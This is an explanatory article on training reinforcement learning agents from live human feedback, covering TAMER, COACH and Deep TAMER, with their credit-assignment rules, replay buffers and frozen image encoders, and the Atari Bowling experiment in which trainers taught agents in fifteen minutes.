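# Training agents from images with live human reward: Deep TAMER, DQN-TAMER and Deep COACH

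## Live human reward and why images were hard for it

Live human reward is a positive or negative signal that a person gives to a computer program while watching it act. The program, called an agent, might be playing a game or steering a robot, and it changes its behaviour to earn more positive signals. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, class this signal as evaluative feedback, which grades what the agent has just done, whereas corrective feedback also indicates what the agent should have done instead.

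Early methods for learning from live human reward, from 2008 onwards, worked on short lists of numbers that engineers had picked to describe the agent's situation. Between 2017 and 2019, Deep TAMER and Deep COACH extended the approach to raw images, and DQN-TAMER combined the person's signals with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. The approach is attractive because someone who knows what good play looks like may be able to teach it in minutes, while an agent learning alone practises for days.

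In a Tetris session, the agent chooses where to put each piece while a person, the trainer, watches. After a piece lands, the trainer presses one key if the placement was good, such as a snug fit, or another if it was bad, such as one that seals off an empty cell. If she has no opinion, she presses nothing, and the next piece falls. Nine people trained agents this way for a study at the University of Texas at Austin, which appeared first in Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008) and again, with a second task added, in their *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Four of the nine had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone set aside about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the actual training, and they told the trainers nothing about how the agent learned.

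### The ordinary setting

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation (in Tetris, the blocks on the board and the falling piece), and takes an action (a place to put the piece). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. A policy may fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. Normally the task supplies a score called the environment reward, such as one point for each line cleared in Tetris, or minus one for each time step before a car reaches the top of a hill.

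An ordinary agent tries to collect as much environment reward as it can over the long run. Formally, it maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy could simply take the action with the largest one. Learning them is slow, because a reward may arrive long after the move that earned it, and only many repetitions show which of the earlier moves deserves the credit. Even Atari games, which people find simple, can take millions of samples, as Poole and Lee point out.

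### TAMER: predict the trainer, then please the trainer

Knox and Stone removed the environment reward altogether. In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns a human reward model, written Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the signal that the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent then repeats a short loop:

1. It reads the state and computes Ĥ(s,a) for every action open to it.
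2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer sends a signal h, it adjusts the model to shrink the gap between h and what the model had predicted.
4. If the trainer sends nothing, it leaves the model alone, since silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away, or has stopped because the agent is good enough.

The model in these experiments was linear, a weighted sum of features. For Tetris Knox and Stone used 22 features that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, among them the height of each column, the differences in height between neighbours and the number of holes. The features f of an action were the changes it would make to those numbers. The prediction was w·f, each feature multiplied by its weight and the results added up, and each signal changed the weights by the rule

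w ← w + α (h − w·f) f

with α a small constant that sets the size of the correction.

In the notation above, TAMER sets γ to zero, so the agent chooses the action it predicts will earn the best immediate signal and ignores all later ones. This would work badly for an ordinary agent. A Tetris player that considers only the next point will bury a hole that loses the game twenty pieces later. But a human trainer sees the hole at once and presses the bad key as the piece lands. Her signal already takes the later consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to predict them. Knox and Stone argue that such a signal works as a label on the behaviour, and learning to predict labels from examples is supervised learning, which is much easier than tracing a distant reward back through a long history.

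The model Ĥ only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if it gets the size of the signals wrong. Knox and Stone also did not find random experimentation necessary, though most reinforcement learners use it. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps pressing the key for negative feedback until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another, which the agent then tries.

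Training with live human reward depends heavily on the trainer, who has to pay attention, know which actions are worth trying, and see soon enough whether an action was good. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for later work.

Even an attentive trainer is slower than most agents. Tetris gave people more than a second per action, but in Mountain Car, the second task, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley and acts about every 150 milliseconds. Nobody can label single actions at that pace. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over a credit window, the stretch of recent behaviour to which a delayed signal could apply. They assumed a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and gave each time step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the signal referred to it:

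credit = ∫ f_delay(x) dx, taken from the end of the time step to its start, in seconds before the signal.

For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, which covers roughly three actions.

The Tetris agents learned quickly but did not reach very high scores. By the third game they cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while a comparable self-taught learner needed about 120 games to reach 50. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, after 3,000 games of practice. Most of the human trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better. Knox and Stone took the figures for the other two methods from other researchers' papers and measured their own trainers on a third run, after two for practice. The exact ratio therefore means little, but these differences in method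 are unlikely to account for a gap between three games and a hundred.

The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car. The nineteen trainers' agents beat a standard algorithm for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Knox and Stone had tuned that algorithm for performance over twenty episodes. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the algorithm.

### Judging an action against present behaviour

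Knox and Stone suspected that trainers' standards rise during training. They wrote that people expect more of the agent as it improves, so a placement that earns praise in the first game may earn nothing in the third. They treated this as a nuisance and recommended learning methods that give recent signals more weight. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the suspicion directly and then based a rival method on it.

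Their participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the participant moved a slider whose labels ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The experimenters coded its position from −50 to 50.

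The dog followed a script instead of learning. For the first two episodes its behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The comparison uses the first step of the third episode, which was the same step in the same place for everyone.

| What the dog had done before | Mean signal for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
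| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed from each of the other groups at p < 0.01. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, because people judge an action against the agent's current behaviour.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves in much this way, the advantage. It is the action value minus what the agent can expect from the same state if it just carries on as usual:

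A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The same mediocre action has a positive advantage for a clumsy agent and a negative one for a skilled agent. Once an agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage falls to zero, which fits the common observation that trainers praise less as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats each signal from the trainer as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly, without first building a model of the trainer.

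The dog study supports this only in part. It clearly shows that the sign of a signal can flip with the agent's history. But a trainer who scored strictly by advantage would give about zero to the alright dog that repeated its usual route, and would punish only the good dog that got worse. The alright dog instead received the harshest mean score, though the difference between those two groups was not significant. Perhaps people were punishing a failure to improve. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't report the number of participants, and the study covers only a single step in one small task. It is safe to conclude that people judge relative to what they have come to expect, but treating their feedback as an advantage is a modelling choice.

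TAMER can unlearn a good habit when the trainer's praise for it fades. Its model treats each signal as a sample of one underlying function, so weaker praise lowers the habit's estimated value, and another action may end up with a higher one. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a wheeled robot. Shifting feedback has since become a standard concern. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts interactive human shaping among twelve families of methods that adapt the learner's guidance during training.

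### What goes wrong with pixels

Neither method could use raw images as input. The COACH robot had a camera, but its designers hand-built the image features around the colours of the two objects it had to recognise, and left learning such features to future work.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) tested its agent on the Atari game Bowling. The agent's state was the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 pixels by 160, which makes 51,200 numbers, compared with 22 for Tetris. A linear model with separate weights for each of the game's four actions would have 204,800 weights. A trainer gives about 1,000 signals, each a key press, in a fifteen-minute session. That is far too little information to determine so many weights, most of which would concern parts of the screen that have no bearing on the game.

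More signals would not have made the linear model work on images, because each pixel's contribution to a weighted sum is independent of the other pixels. Whether a bowler should release the ball depends on where he stands in relation to the pins, and whether to spin it depends on where the ball is heading. Both positions and directions have to be worked out from combinations of pixels. This weakness didn't show in Tetris because the model was given features such as "number of holes", a complicated function of the board that a person had worked out how to compute before learning began.

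Trainers also gave feedback late in Bowling. They tended to wait until they could count the fallen pins, so the signal usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging, which is 40 to 80 time steps at about twenty steps a second. This delay comes from the game more than from the use of images, and it would also affect a Bowling agent with hand-made features. But the credit window has to be wide enough to cover the delay, so it includes many frames in which the ball is only rolling. Each signal then carries less information about the action that mattered, although a model learning from images needs more.

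### Tools from deep learning

Convolutional networks were already an established way to handle the size of images in deep learning. They slide small filters, each covering a patch a few pixels wide, across an image and use the same weights at every position. A filter that has learned to detect a ball in one corner therefore detects it everywhere, and the network needs far fewer weights than one that treats each pixel separately. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the network can detect shapes from edges and arrangements from shapes.

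A convolutional network still has tens of thousands of weights or more, which is a lot to learn from key presses. An autoencoder can learn most of them without a trainer. Its encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt image match the original as closely as possible, so nobody has to label the images. An agent that presses buttons at random can supply them before the trainer starts. Afterwards, the engineers discard the decoder and use the encoder's output in place of hand-made features. In Deep TAMER, the encoder reduces 51,200 pixel values to 100 numbers. However, the encoder learns to preserve whatever helps to rebuild the image, so it can lose a ball of a few pixels, which contributes little to the total error however much it matters to the game.

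The most influential image-based learner of the time was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind described in 2015. DQN is a convolutional network that takes in Atari screens and outputs an estimated action value for each possible move. After a move, it adjusts its weights to bring its estimate for that move closer to the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next move.

Consecutive screens are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to become unstable. So DQN keeps a replay buffer, a large store of past experience in which each entry records a state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. It trains on small random groups from the store, called mini-batches, and averages the corrections from each group into one update. Performance deteriorated severely without the buffer, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.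 A replay buffer is also appealing for live human reward because it lets the agent learn from each key press more than once. Each press takes human effort, and the original TAMER learned from it only once.

Agents trained with live human reward could not use as much data as DQN. Warnell and colleagues note that methods like DQN need tens of millions of frames to learn to play an Atari game well. At the twenty frames a second of their own experiment, a person would need almost six days without a break to watch just ten million.

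Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by letting the agent practise without a person watching. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better, because they had found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. One network fitted a reward function to the answers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on that function. Simulated robots took 700 comparisons and Atari games 5,500, which required between half an hour and five hours of human time. The method also needs a lot of simulated experience. Warnell and colleagues put it at around 10 million time steps while the person is involved. The Atari runs of Christiano and colleagues lasted 50 million, although their agent learned one unusual skill, keeping level with other cars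 in a driving game, in 4 million frames. A fast simulator makes that much experience practical, but it is impossible to collect on a robot in a real room. Christiano and colleagues thought it infeasible to learn Atari games only while a trainer is watching, because a good policy requires thousands of hours of play. Warnell and colleagues set out to show that fifteen minutes would be enough for at least one of those games.

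## How Deep TAMER learns a trainer's judgement from pixels

Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed Deep TAMER with Peter Stone, who had devised TAMER with Knox nine years earlier. They posted the method in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2018. Like a TAMER agent, a Deep TAMER agent predicts the trainer's signal for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. But its predictions come from a neural network, which learns from each key press many times instead of once.

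The network has two parts:

Ĥ(s,a) = z(f(s), a)

The encoder, f, turns the screen images into a short list of numbers. The second part, z, uses that list to predict the trainer's signal for each action. The encoder learns before the trainer starts giving feedback and never changes afterwards, so her feedback changes only z.

### Before the trainer arrives

An autoencoder first trains on M states saved from random play in a simulator. Its decoder g mirrors the structure of the encoder f, and training looks for the weights that minimise the average squared error between each state s and its rebuilt version:

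(1/M) Σ ‖sᵢ − g(f(sᵢ))‖²

The double bars mean that the differences between the original and rebuilt pixels are squared and added up. The encoder reduces the 51,200 pixel values of a state to 100 numbers and has 76,035 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Warnell and colleagues froze the encoder after this stage.

This preparation takes no human effort, but the paper's fifteen-minute figure doesn't include it. Warnell and colleagues correctly point out that their method needs no simulator while the person is teaching, which matters for robots, but they did use one beforehand. A robot without a simulator would have to collect its images by moving at random for a while, which not every robot can do safely.

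Freezing the encoder leaves much less to learn from the trainer. The second part of the network has two layers of 16 units, followed by four outputs, one for each action in Bowling (do nothing, up, down and bowl). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and, in the two inner layers, passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The parameters come to:

- first layer: 100 × 16 weights + 16 constants = 1,616
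- second layer: 16 × 16 weights + 16 constants = 272
- outputs: 16 × 4 weights + 4 constants = 68

The total is 1,956, or about 2.5 per cent of the whole network. A linear model on the raw pixels would have needed 204,800. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) also froze their agent's encoder, because this guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned when it trains on something new. They noted that one encoder can also serve several tasks in the same environment.

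Even so, 1,956 parameters is a lot to train from one person pressing two keys. A trainer in Bowling gives a signal about once every 25 time steps, or around 720 in fifteen minutes, so there are nearly three parameters for every key press.

### The live loop

Once the trainer starts, the agent goes through the same cycle about twenty times a second:

1. It reads the two latest screens, and the encoder reduces them to 100 numbers.
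2. The second part of the network computes four predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest.
3. The agent records the state, the action, and the times at which the step began and ended.
4. If the trainer has just pressed a key, the agent finds all the recent steps to which the signal could refer. It stores them together with the signal and updates the network on them at once.
5. On every tenth step, it also updates the network on a random selection of the signals stored so far.

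The four outputs follow the design of DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They gave the network one output per action so that a single pass would evaluate all the actions. Feeding the action in as an input would have taken a separate pass for each. Deep TAMER's network is small enough that a consumer laptop can run the whole system.

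Each signal corrects the network only through the output for the action the agent took, so a signal about bowling does not change the final weights for "up". It does change the two layers that all four outputs share, which also shifts the predictions for the other actions a little, not always in a helpful direction.

### Which frames a key press refers to

The agent scores its mistakes with a weighted squared error. For one time step and one signal h, the loss is

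ℓ = w · (Ĥ(s,a) − h)²

Each update changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss most steeply, a procedure called gradient descent. The importance weight w is the assumed probability that the signal refers to that step. If the step began at time tˢ and ended at tᵉ, and the signal came at tᶠ, then

w = ∫ f_delay(t) dt, from t = tᶠ − tᵉ to t = tᶠ − tˢ

where f_delay is a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. This is the same calculation that Knox and Stone used for credit in Mountain Car. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely, a much wider range than the 0.2 to 0.6 seconds of Mountain Car. (They give the lower limit as 0.2 when they define the method and as 0.28 when they discuss the experiments. The difference is less than two time steps.)

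Suppose the trainer presses a key at 10.0 seconds. The signal can refer to anything that happened between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds. At twenty steps a second, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the credit window covers 3.8 / 0.05 = 76 steps. Each has a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013, and the weights add up to 1. A step at 5 seconds has a weight of zero, so the agent leaves it out.

With this distribution, every step inside the window gets the same weight. The step in which the bowler released the ball gets 0.013, and so does each of the dozens of steps in which the ball was only rolling. A distribution with a peak would favour some delays over others, though the one alternative that Warnell and colleagues tried did worse. In either case, the weight depends only on timing, and the method doesn't use the content of the frames to work out which of them the trainer had in mind.

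As a result, most of what the agent learns from a single key press is wrong. If the trainer meant to praise the release, the signal also raises the prediction for doing nothing in each of the following frames and for the moves the bowler made just before. Each signal covers 76 steps and a new one arrives about every 25, so a typical step is covered by about three signals, which may conflict.

Repetition repairs much of this. For any state and action, the prediction that minimises the loss is the weighted average of all the signals whose windows have covered it:

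Ĥ(s,a) = Σ w h / Σ w

A trainer might give +1 after each of ten throws from a good position and −1 after each of ten throws from a bad one. The signals for releasing the ball then average +1 from the good position and −1 from the bad one. A frame that looks the same after both kinds of throw, such as one of the bowler waiting for his next turn, gets ten signals of each kind, so its average is zero. The agent learns to prefer the good position even though no single signal was enough to identify the action that mattered.

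The averaging works only for frames that appear in both good and bad sequences. Criticism always follows a ball on its way to a miss, so the predicted reward for doing nothing while it rolls will be low, although by then doing nothing may be as good as any other action. This is often harmless because the agent only compares actions within the same state, but if the prediction for doing nothing falls below the one for spinning the ball, the agent tries a spin. That may even help in Bowling, but in a task where a needless action does harm, the trainer would have to notice the fault and correct it.

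### One loss per frame, or one per window

The original TAMER handled the credit window differently. Where actions came too fast to label one by one, Knox and Stone first computed a weighted sum of the predictions for all the steps in the window, and then compared that one number with the signal. Their pseudocode calculates the error as

error = h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

where cᵢ is the credit for step i. Its update rule is the gradient step for the loss ½(h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ))². Warnell and colleagues print TAMER's loss with the square in another place, as ½(h − Σ wᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ)²). This must be a slip. An agent could make that expression as low as it liked by letting its predictions grow without limit, whatever the trainer's signals were.

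TAMER and Deep TAMER can respond very differently to the same key press. Suppose a window contains only two steps, a throw and a roll, each with a weight of one half, and the signal is +1. The model predicts 2 for the throw and 0 for the roll. The weighted sum is 1, which matches the signal, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the signal separately. The prediction for the throw is too high by 1 and the prediction for the roll is too low by 1, so Deep TAMER moves both towards 1.

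Because the weights add up to 1, the exact relation is simple. With m for the weighted average of the predictions in the window,

Σ wᵢ(Ĥᵢ − h)² = (m − h)² + Σ wᵢ(Ĥᵢ − m)²

The first term on the right is TAMER's loss, apart from the factor of one half. The second term measures how much the predictions within the window differ from one another. Deep TAMER therefore penalises a model for predicting that one frame in the window is much better than its neighbours, even though such predictions are often correct.

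Warnell and colleagues preferred their version because they thought it better reflects the intuition that a signal applies to individual actions, a hypothesis they did not test separately. Knox and Stone's own assumptions provide a good argument for it. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal is about exactly one step, and defined a step's credit as the probability that the signal is about that step. The expected squared error for the step the trainer meant is then Σ cᵢ(Ĥᵢ − h)², which is Deep TAMER's loss. TAMER's formula fits better if the trainer is grading the whole stretch of behaviour at once, and people probably do some of each. Knox and Stone accepted that their assumption would sometimes be false, but expected little harm because the credit is spread over several steps.

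With TAMER's loss, only the total has to match, so a model can learn over many signals to put most of the prediction on the step that explains them. Deep TAMER lacks this advantage because its loss leads to averages, which distinguish less sharply between steps. In the example of the twenty throws, both methods would still rank a release from the good position above one from the bad position, and an agent that always takes the highest prediction needs only the ranking.

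Poole and Lee describe another method, in which the agent computes a single label for each step by adding up all the later signals that could refer to it, each multiplied by its weight. A step with several signals therefore gets a larger label, whereas Deep TAMER keeps the signals as separate examples and learns a prediction that falls between them.

### Learning from each press many times

The agent stores every signal in a feedback replay buffer, together with all the steps in its credit window, and never deletes any of them. Warnell and colleagues report that a session typically yields on the order of 1,000 signals, which is few enough to keep them all. Mnih and colleagues' version of DQN kept only the latest million frames and overwrote the older ones.

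The agent uses these data for two kinds of update. When a new signal arrives, the agent immediately updates the network on that signal's window, so every key press has some effect on its behaviour right away. This matters because the trainer could not otherwise tell whether the agent had taken her last correction into account. The second kind of update runs once every ten steps, whether or not the trainer has given any feedback. The agent picks several signals from the buffer at random, combines all the steps in their windows into a mini-batch, and averages the gradients into one update. Four signals, for example, give a mini-batch of 4 × 76 = 304 steps.

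Over a session of fifteen minutes, the figures in the paper imply roughly the following totals:

| | Rate | Total in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 20 a second | 18,000 |
| Signals from the trainer | 1 every 25 steps | 720 |
| Updates on a new signal | 1 per signal | 720 |
| Updates from the buffer | 1 every 10 steps | 1,800 |
| Pairs of a step and a signal in the buffer at the end | 76 per signal | about 54,700 |

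The network gets about 2,500 updates, more than two thirds of which reuse old signals. The 54,700 stored pairs overstate the amount of data, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and share the same label, so 76 of them contain little more information than one. The real limit is still the number of key presses. Arumugam and colleagues complained that the Deep TAMER paper has no results on how many signals it took to train an agent, which made its efficiency hard to judge. The paper gives the typical number for a session but doesn't break it down by trainer or relate it to the score.

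Warnell and colleagues say they use a buffer because feedback is sparse, not to stabilise learning, which they regard as the purpose of buffers in deep reinforcement learning. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a paper on combining human signals with DQN, instead says that Deep TAMER borrowed the technique from DQN to stabilise the network.

Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for DQN's replay buffer, and these apply to Deep TAMER to different degrees. One was that the agent can use each piece of experience in many updates, which is why Deep TAMER has a feedback replay buffer. Another was that consecutive frames are strongly correlated, which makes learning from them in order inefficient. Deep TAMER has this problem too, since an update on a new signal uses 76 nearly identical frames with one label. The scheduled updates should reduce the problem by mixing frames from different parts of the session.

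Their remaining reason was that an agent's current policy determines what data it collects next. This feedback loop can push the policy further in the same direction until learning oscillates or breaks down. Deep TAMER has this loop too, but it lacks a second one that makes the problem worse in DQN. DQN trains its network towards a target that includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so each update also moves the target. Deep TAMER's target is the trainer's signal, which doesn't change after she presses the key. Warnell and colleagues are therefore right that instability was a smaller problem for them, though their buffer very likely still steadies learning.

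The agent draws signals from early in the session far more often than later ones, because they spend longer in the buffer and share it with few others at first. The paper does not discuss this side effect. If each mini-batch contains four signals chosen uniformly at random, then at the rates above the agent will draw the first signal about 72 times by the end of the session, one from the halfway point about seven times, and one from three quarters of the way through about three times.

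Deep TAMER samples evenly from its stored signals, which gives old signals more weight than new ones, apart from the one immediate update that each new signal receives. This would not matter if trainers applied the same standard throughout. Warnell and colleagues assume that they do, since the network is supposed to approximate a fixed hidden function H(s,a) in the trainer's mind. But Knox and Stone had already suspected that trainers' standards rise, and had wanted a learning algorithm that could handle such changes. MacGlashan and colleagues had then confirmed that people's signals shift with the agent's behaviour.

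Suppose a trainer praises a mediocre throw twenty times in the first few minutes, when hitting any pin is progress, and later starts to criticise it. It takes twenty criticisms to bring the average of the stored signals back to zero. The agent may abandon the throw sooner if it predicts better feedback for another action, but the old praise delays the change. The buffer does offer some protection when a trainer stops praising a good habit because she now takes it for granted. Her silence adds nothing to the buffer, so the agent keeps training on the praise already stored there.

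Arumugam and colleagues object more broadly that the TAMER framework ignores how people actually give feedback, and that its agents can therefore forget behaviour they have learned. Poole and Lee also cite studies in which TAMER agents forgot, or generalised poorly, after people gave varying signals in similar states. Those findings concern TAMER in general, and replay may have made Deep TAMER less prone to forgetting than its predecessor. Deep TAMER still assumes that H is fixed, and its network cannot correct this assumption because it does not receive the time of each signal or how well the agent was playing.

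### What the design gives up

Deep TAMER has no separate mechanism for exploration. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, and it tries something new only when an update changes which action that is. DQN begins with completely random play and reduces the share of random actions to a tenth over the first million frames. A session with a trainer lasts only 18,000 steps, which is too short for such a schedule. Random actions would also confuse the trainer, who could not tell whether the agent had chosen a bad action or taken it at random.

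Knox and Stone had found greedy choice sufficient in their own tasks, but they noted that it fails if there are good actions that the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate. In Bowling, an agent that has found a throw worth seven pins will keep repeating it as long as the trainer is content. To make it try another, she has to keep pressing the negative key for a throw that is quite good, without knowing whether the next one will be better. A trainer who has never discovered the best way to spin the ball has no particular reason to do this. The agent may still find a better throw by accident as its predictions shift, and then she only has to recognise that the result is better.

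The agent also does no planning. Like TAMER, it considers only the predicted signal for the present action. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of TAMER that learns a value function on top of the human reward model. That agent picks the action with the highest discounted sum of predicted signals, so it can pass up immediate praise to get more later. With a discount factor of zero, it behaves like ordinary TAMER. Knox and Stone considered such calculations unnecessary, and for an agent that learns from images they would bring back the slow process of tracing later rewards to earlier actions.

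Without planning, what the agent learns from a signal depends on the credit window. A trainer who waits for the pins to fall can judge the outcome, and her signal still applies to the throw if she responds within four seconds of it. If she presses the key three seconds after the release, the window also includes the last second of the bowler's walk up or down the lane. The signal doesn't apply to the earlier part of the walk, even though the whole walk determined where the bowler threw from. The trainer can make up for this by praising the bowler's approach as it happens. If she waits more than four seconds after the release, her signal applies only to the rolling ball and what came after.

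A wider window would catch these cases, but it would spread each signal over even more irrelevant frames. The right width depends on the game, and someone has to choose it before training begins. No single window would suit a task where some mistakes show immediately and others only after half a minute.

Because the agent compares the network's outputs one by one, it also needs a short, fixed list of actions. This works for a game with four buttons, but not for a steering wheel that can turn to any angle. CREW's *Algorithm Example*, part of the documentation for a later research platform, removes this restriction by adding a second network that learns to propose the action with the highest predicted signal.

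The frozen encoder may be the most serious limitation, since the trainer has no influence on it. If its 100 output numbers don't encode the ball's position, the agent can't learn to act on it, however much feedback the trainer gives. Training to reconstruct the screen hardly penalises an encoder for leaving the ball out, because a four-by-four-pixel ball covers only 16 of the screen's 25,600 pixels, or 0.06 per cent. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) notes that the same objective also rewards a network for encoding noise and other details irrelevant to the task.

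Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, tested how much information such encoders preserve. They extracted the true positions of objects and other facts from the memory of 22 Atari games, including Bowling. They trained several encoders on screens from random play, froze them, and checked whether a linear classifier could predict those facts from the encoder's output. They scored the results by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

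| Encoder | Bowling, all facts | Positions of small objects, all 22 games |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Variational autoencoder, trained to rebuild the screen | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Network trained to predict the next screen | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| ST-DIM, trained to recognise which screens follow each other | 0.96 | 0.51 |
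| Network trained on the true answers | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The autoencoder did hardly better than an untrained network. ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues proposed, learns to tell pairs of consecutive screens from non-consecutive pairs instead of reconstructing images. It does this patch by patch, so even a small moving ball is useful evidence. Anand and colleagues think the autoencoder did badly on small objects because it has to reconstruct every pixel, and getting a few wrong adds little to its total error.

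The test closely resembles Deep TAMER's setup, but its autoencoder was a variational one, which has an extra constraint on its output, and it produced 256 numbers instead of 100. The classifier was also linear, whereas Deep TAMER's two further layers can extract information that a linear classifier misses. The Bowling score is weaker evidence about the ball than it seems, because only two of the sixteen facts that Anand and colleagues labelled in that game are the ball's coordinates, while ten belong to a miscellaneous group that includes whether each pin is standing. The test makes it doubtful that pretraining gave Deep TAMER much beyond a shorter input, but it doesn't prove that the ball was missing from that input.

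Other researchers have seen small objects disappear in practice. *Drama* (2024), which trains agents partly on network-generated screens, reports that the generated screens for the game Breakout often had no ball and that the agent played badly. With a larger model, most screens had the ball and the agent played better, although the larger model may well have improved in other ways too. *ILeSiA* (2024) used an autoencoder to detect a robot arm's faults from camera images. With only about 12 numbers to describe each image, the autoencoder blurred the rotation of a peg that the robot was handling. *ILeSiA* recommends retraining the autoencoder on new images after each run, which Deep TAMER cannot do because its encoder is frozen.

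The encoder is trained only on screens that a random player reaches, but as an agent improves, it gets into situations that a random player rarely sees. This matters little in Bowling, where the lane, the bowler and the pins look much the same however well one plays. In a game with many rooms or levels, the trainer might lead the agent to a part of the game that the encoder was never trained on.

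## The Atari Bowling experiment and its comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on one game, Atari Bowling. On each turn, the player moves the bowler up or down to choose a spot and then sends the ball towards the pins. While the ball rolls, the player can make it spin up or down, but only once. The agent needs four actions for this. Deep reinforcement learning agents usually choose among six in this game, the number listed in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), so Deep TAMER had a slightly simpler choice.

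Atari Bowling is scored like ordinary ten-pin bowling. A game has ten turns of up to two balls each, and a player who knocks down all ten pins with the first ball (a strike) also gets the points of the next two balls as a bonus. The Atari version gives no extra balls after the tenth turn. Warnell and colleagues therefore put the maximum score at 270, with 30 points for each of the first eight turns, 20 for the ninth and 10 for the tenth. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists a human record of 300, which these rules would not allow. A more useful reference point for the results is 90, the most a player can score without ever clearing all ten pins in a turn.

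The points appear only after the ball hits the pins, seconds and dozens of actions after the throw. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to learn from the score alone which actions earned the points.

### Nine trainers, fifteen minutes each

Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER. Each first played two complete games of Bowling, which introduced them to the game and gave the experimenters a human score for comparison. They then practised giving feedback for ten minutes, during which they could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and each person trained it from scratch for fifteen minutes.

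A comparison group followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, which applied its linear model directly to the screen images. One version of the paper reports five people in this group, and another reports nine.

Fifteen minutes is probably enough for about seven games. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) recorded a person playing five games of Bowling in 9,991 actions. Each action lasted four video frames, so at the console's sixty frames a second a game takes a little over two minutes. If Warnell and colleagues ran the game at about that speed, each trainer watched about 70 turns, or 70 to 140 throws. At their usual rate of feedback, trainers would have given five to ten signals per throw.

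### What the agents scored

In Warnell and colleagues' learning curves, the nine agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes. After fifteen minutes, it passed the score of the professional games tester who had played for DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. The tester averaged 154.8 and an agent acting at random gets 23.1, according to *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which reprints DeepMind's figures. A score of about 155 requires regular strikes or spares (clearing the pins with both balls), so the agents had clearly learned to bowl.

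Six of the nine agents outscored their own trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs. This is limited evidence because each trainer's score came from only two games, and Bowling scores vary a lot from game to game. Hester and colleagues' player, for example, scored from 89 to 149 in five attempts. The trainers also played before the training sessions. They might have played better after watching an agent bowl for 25 minutes, but Warnell and colleagues did not test them again.

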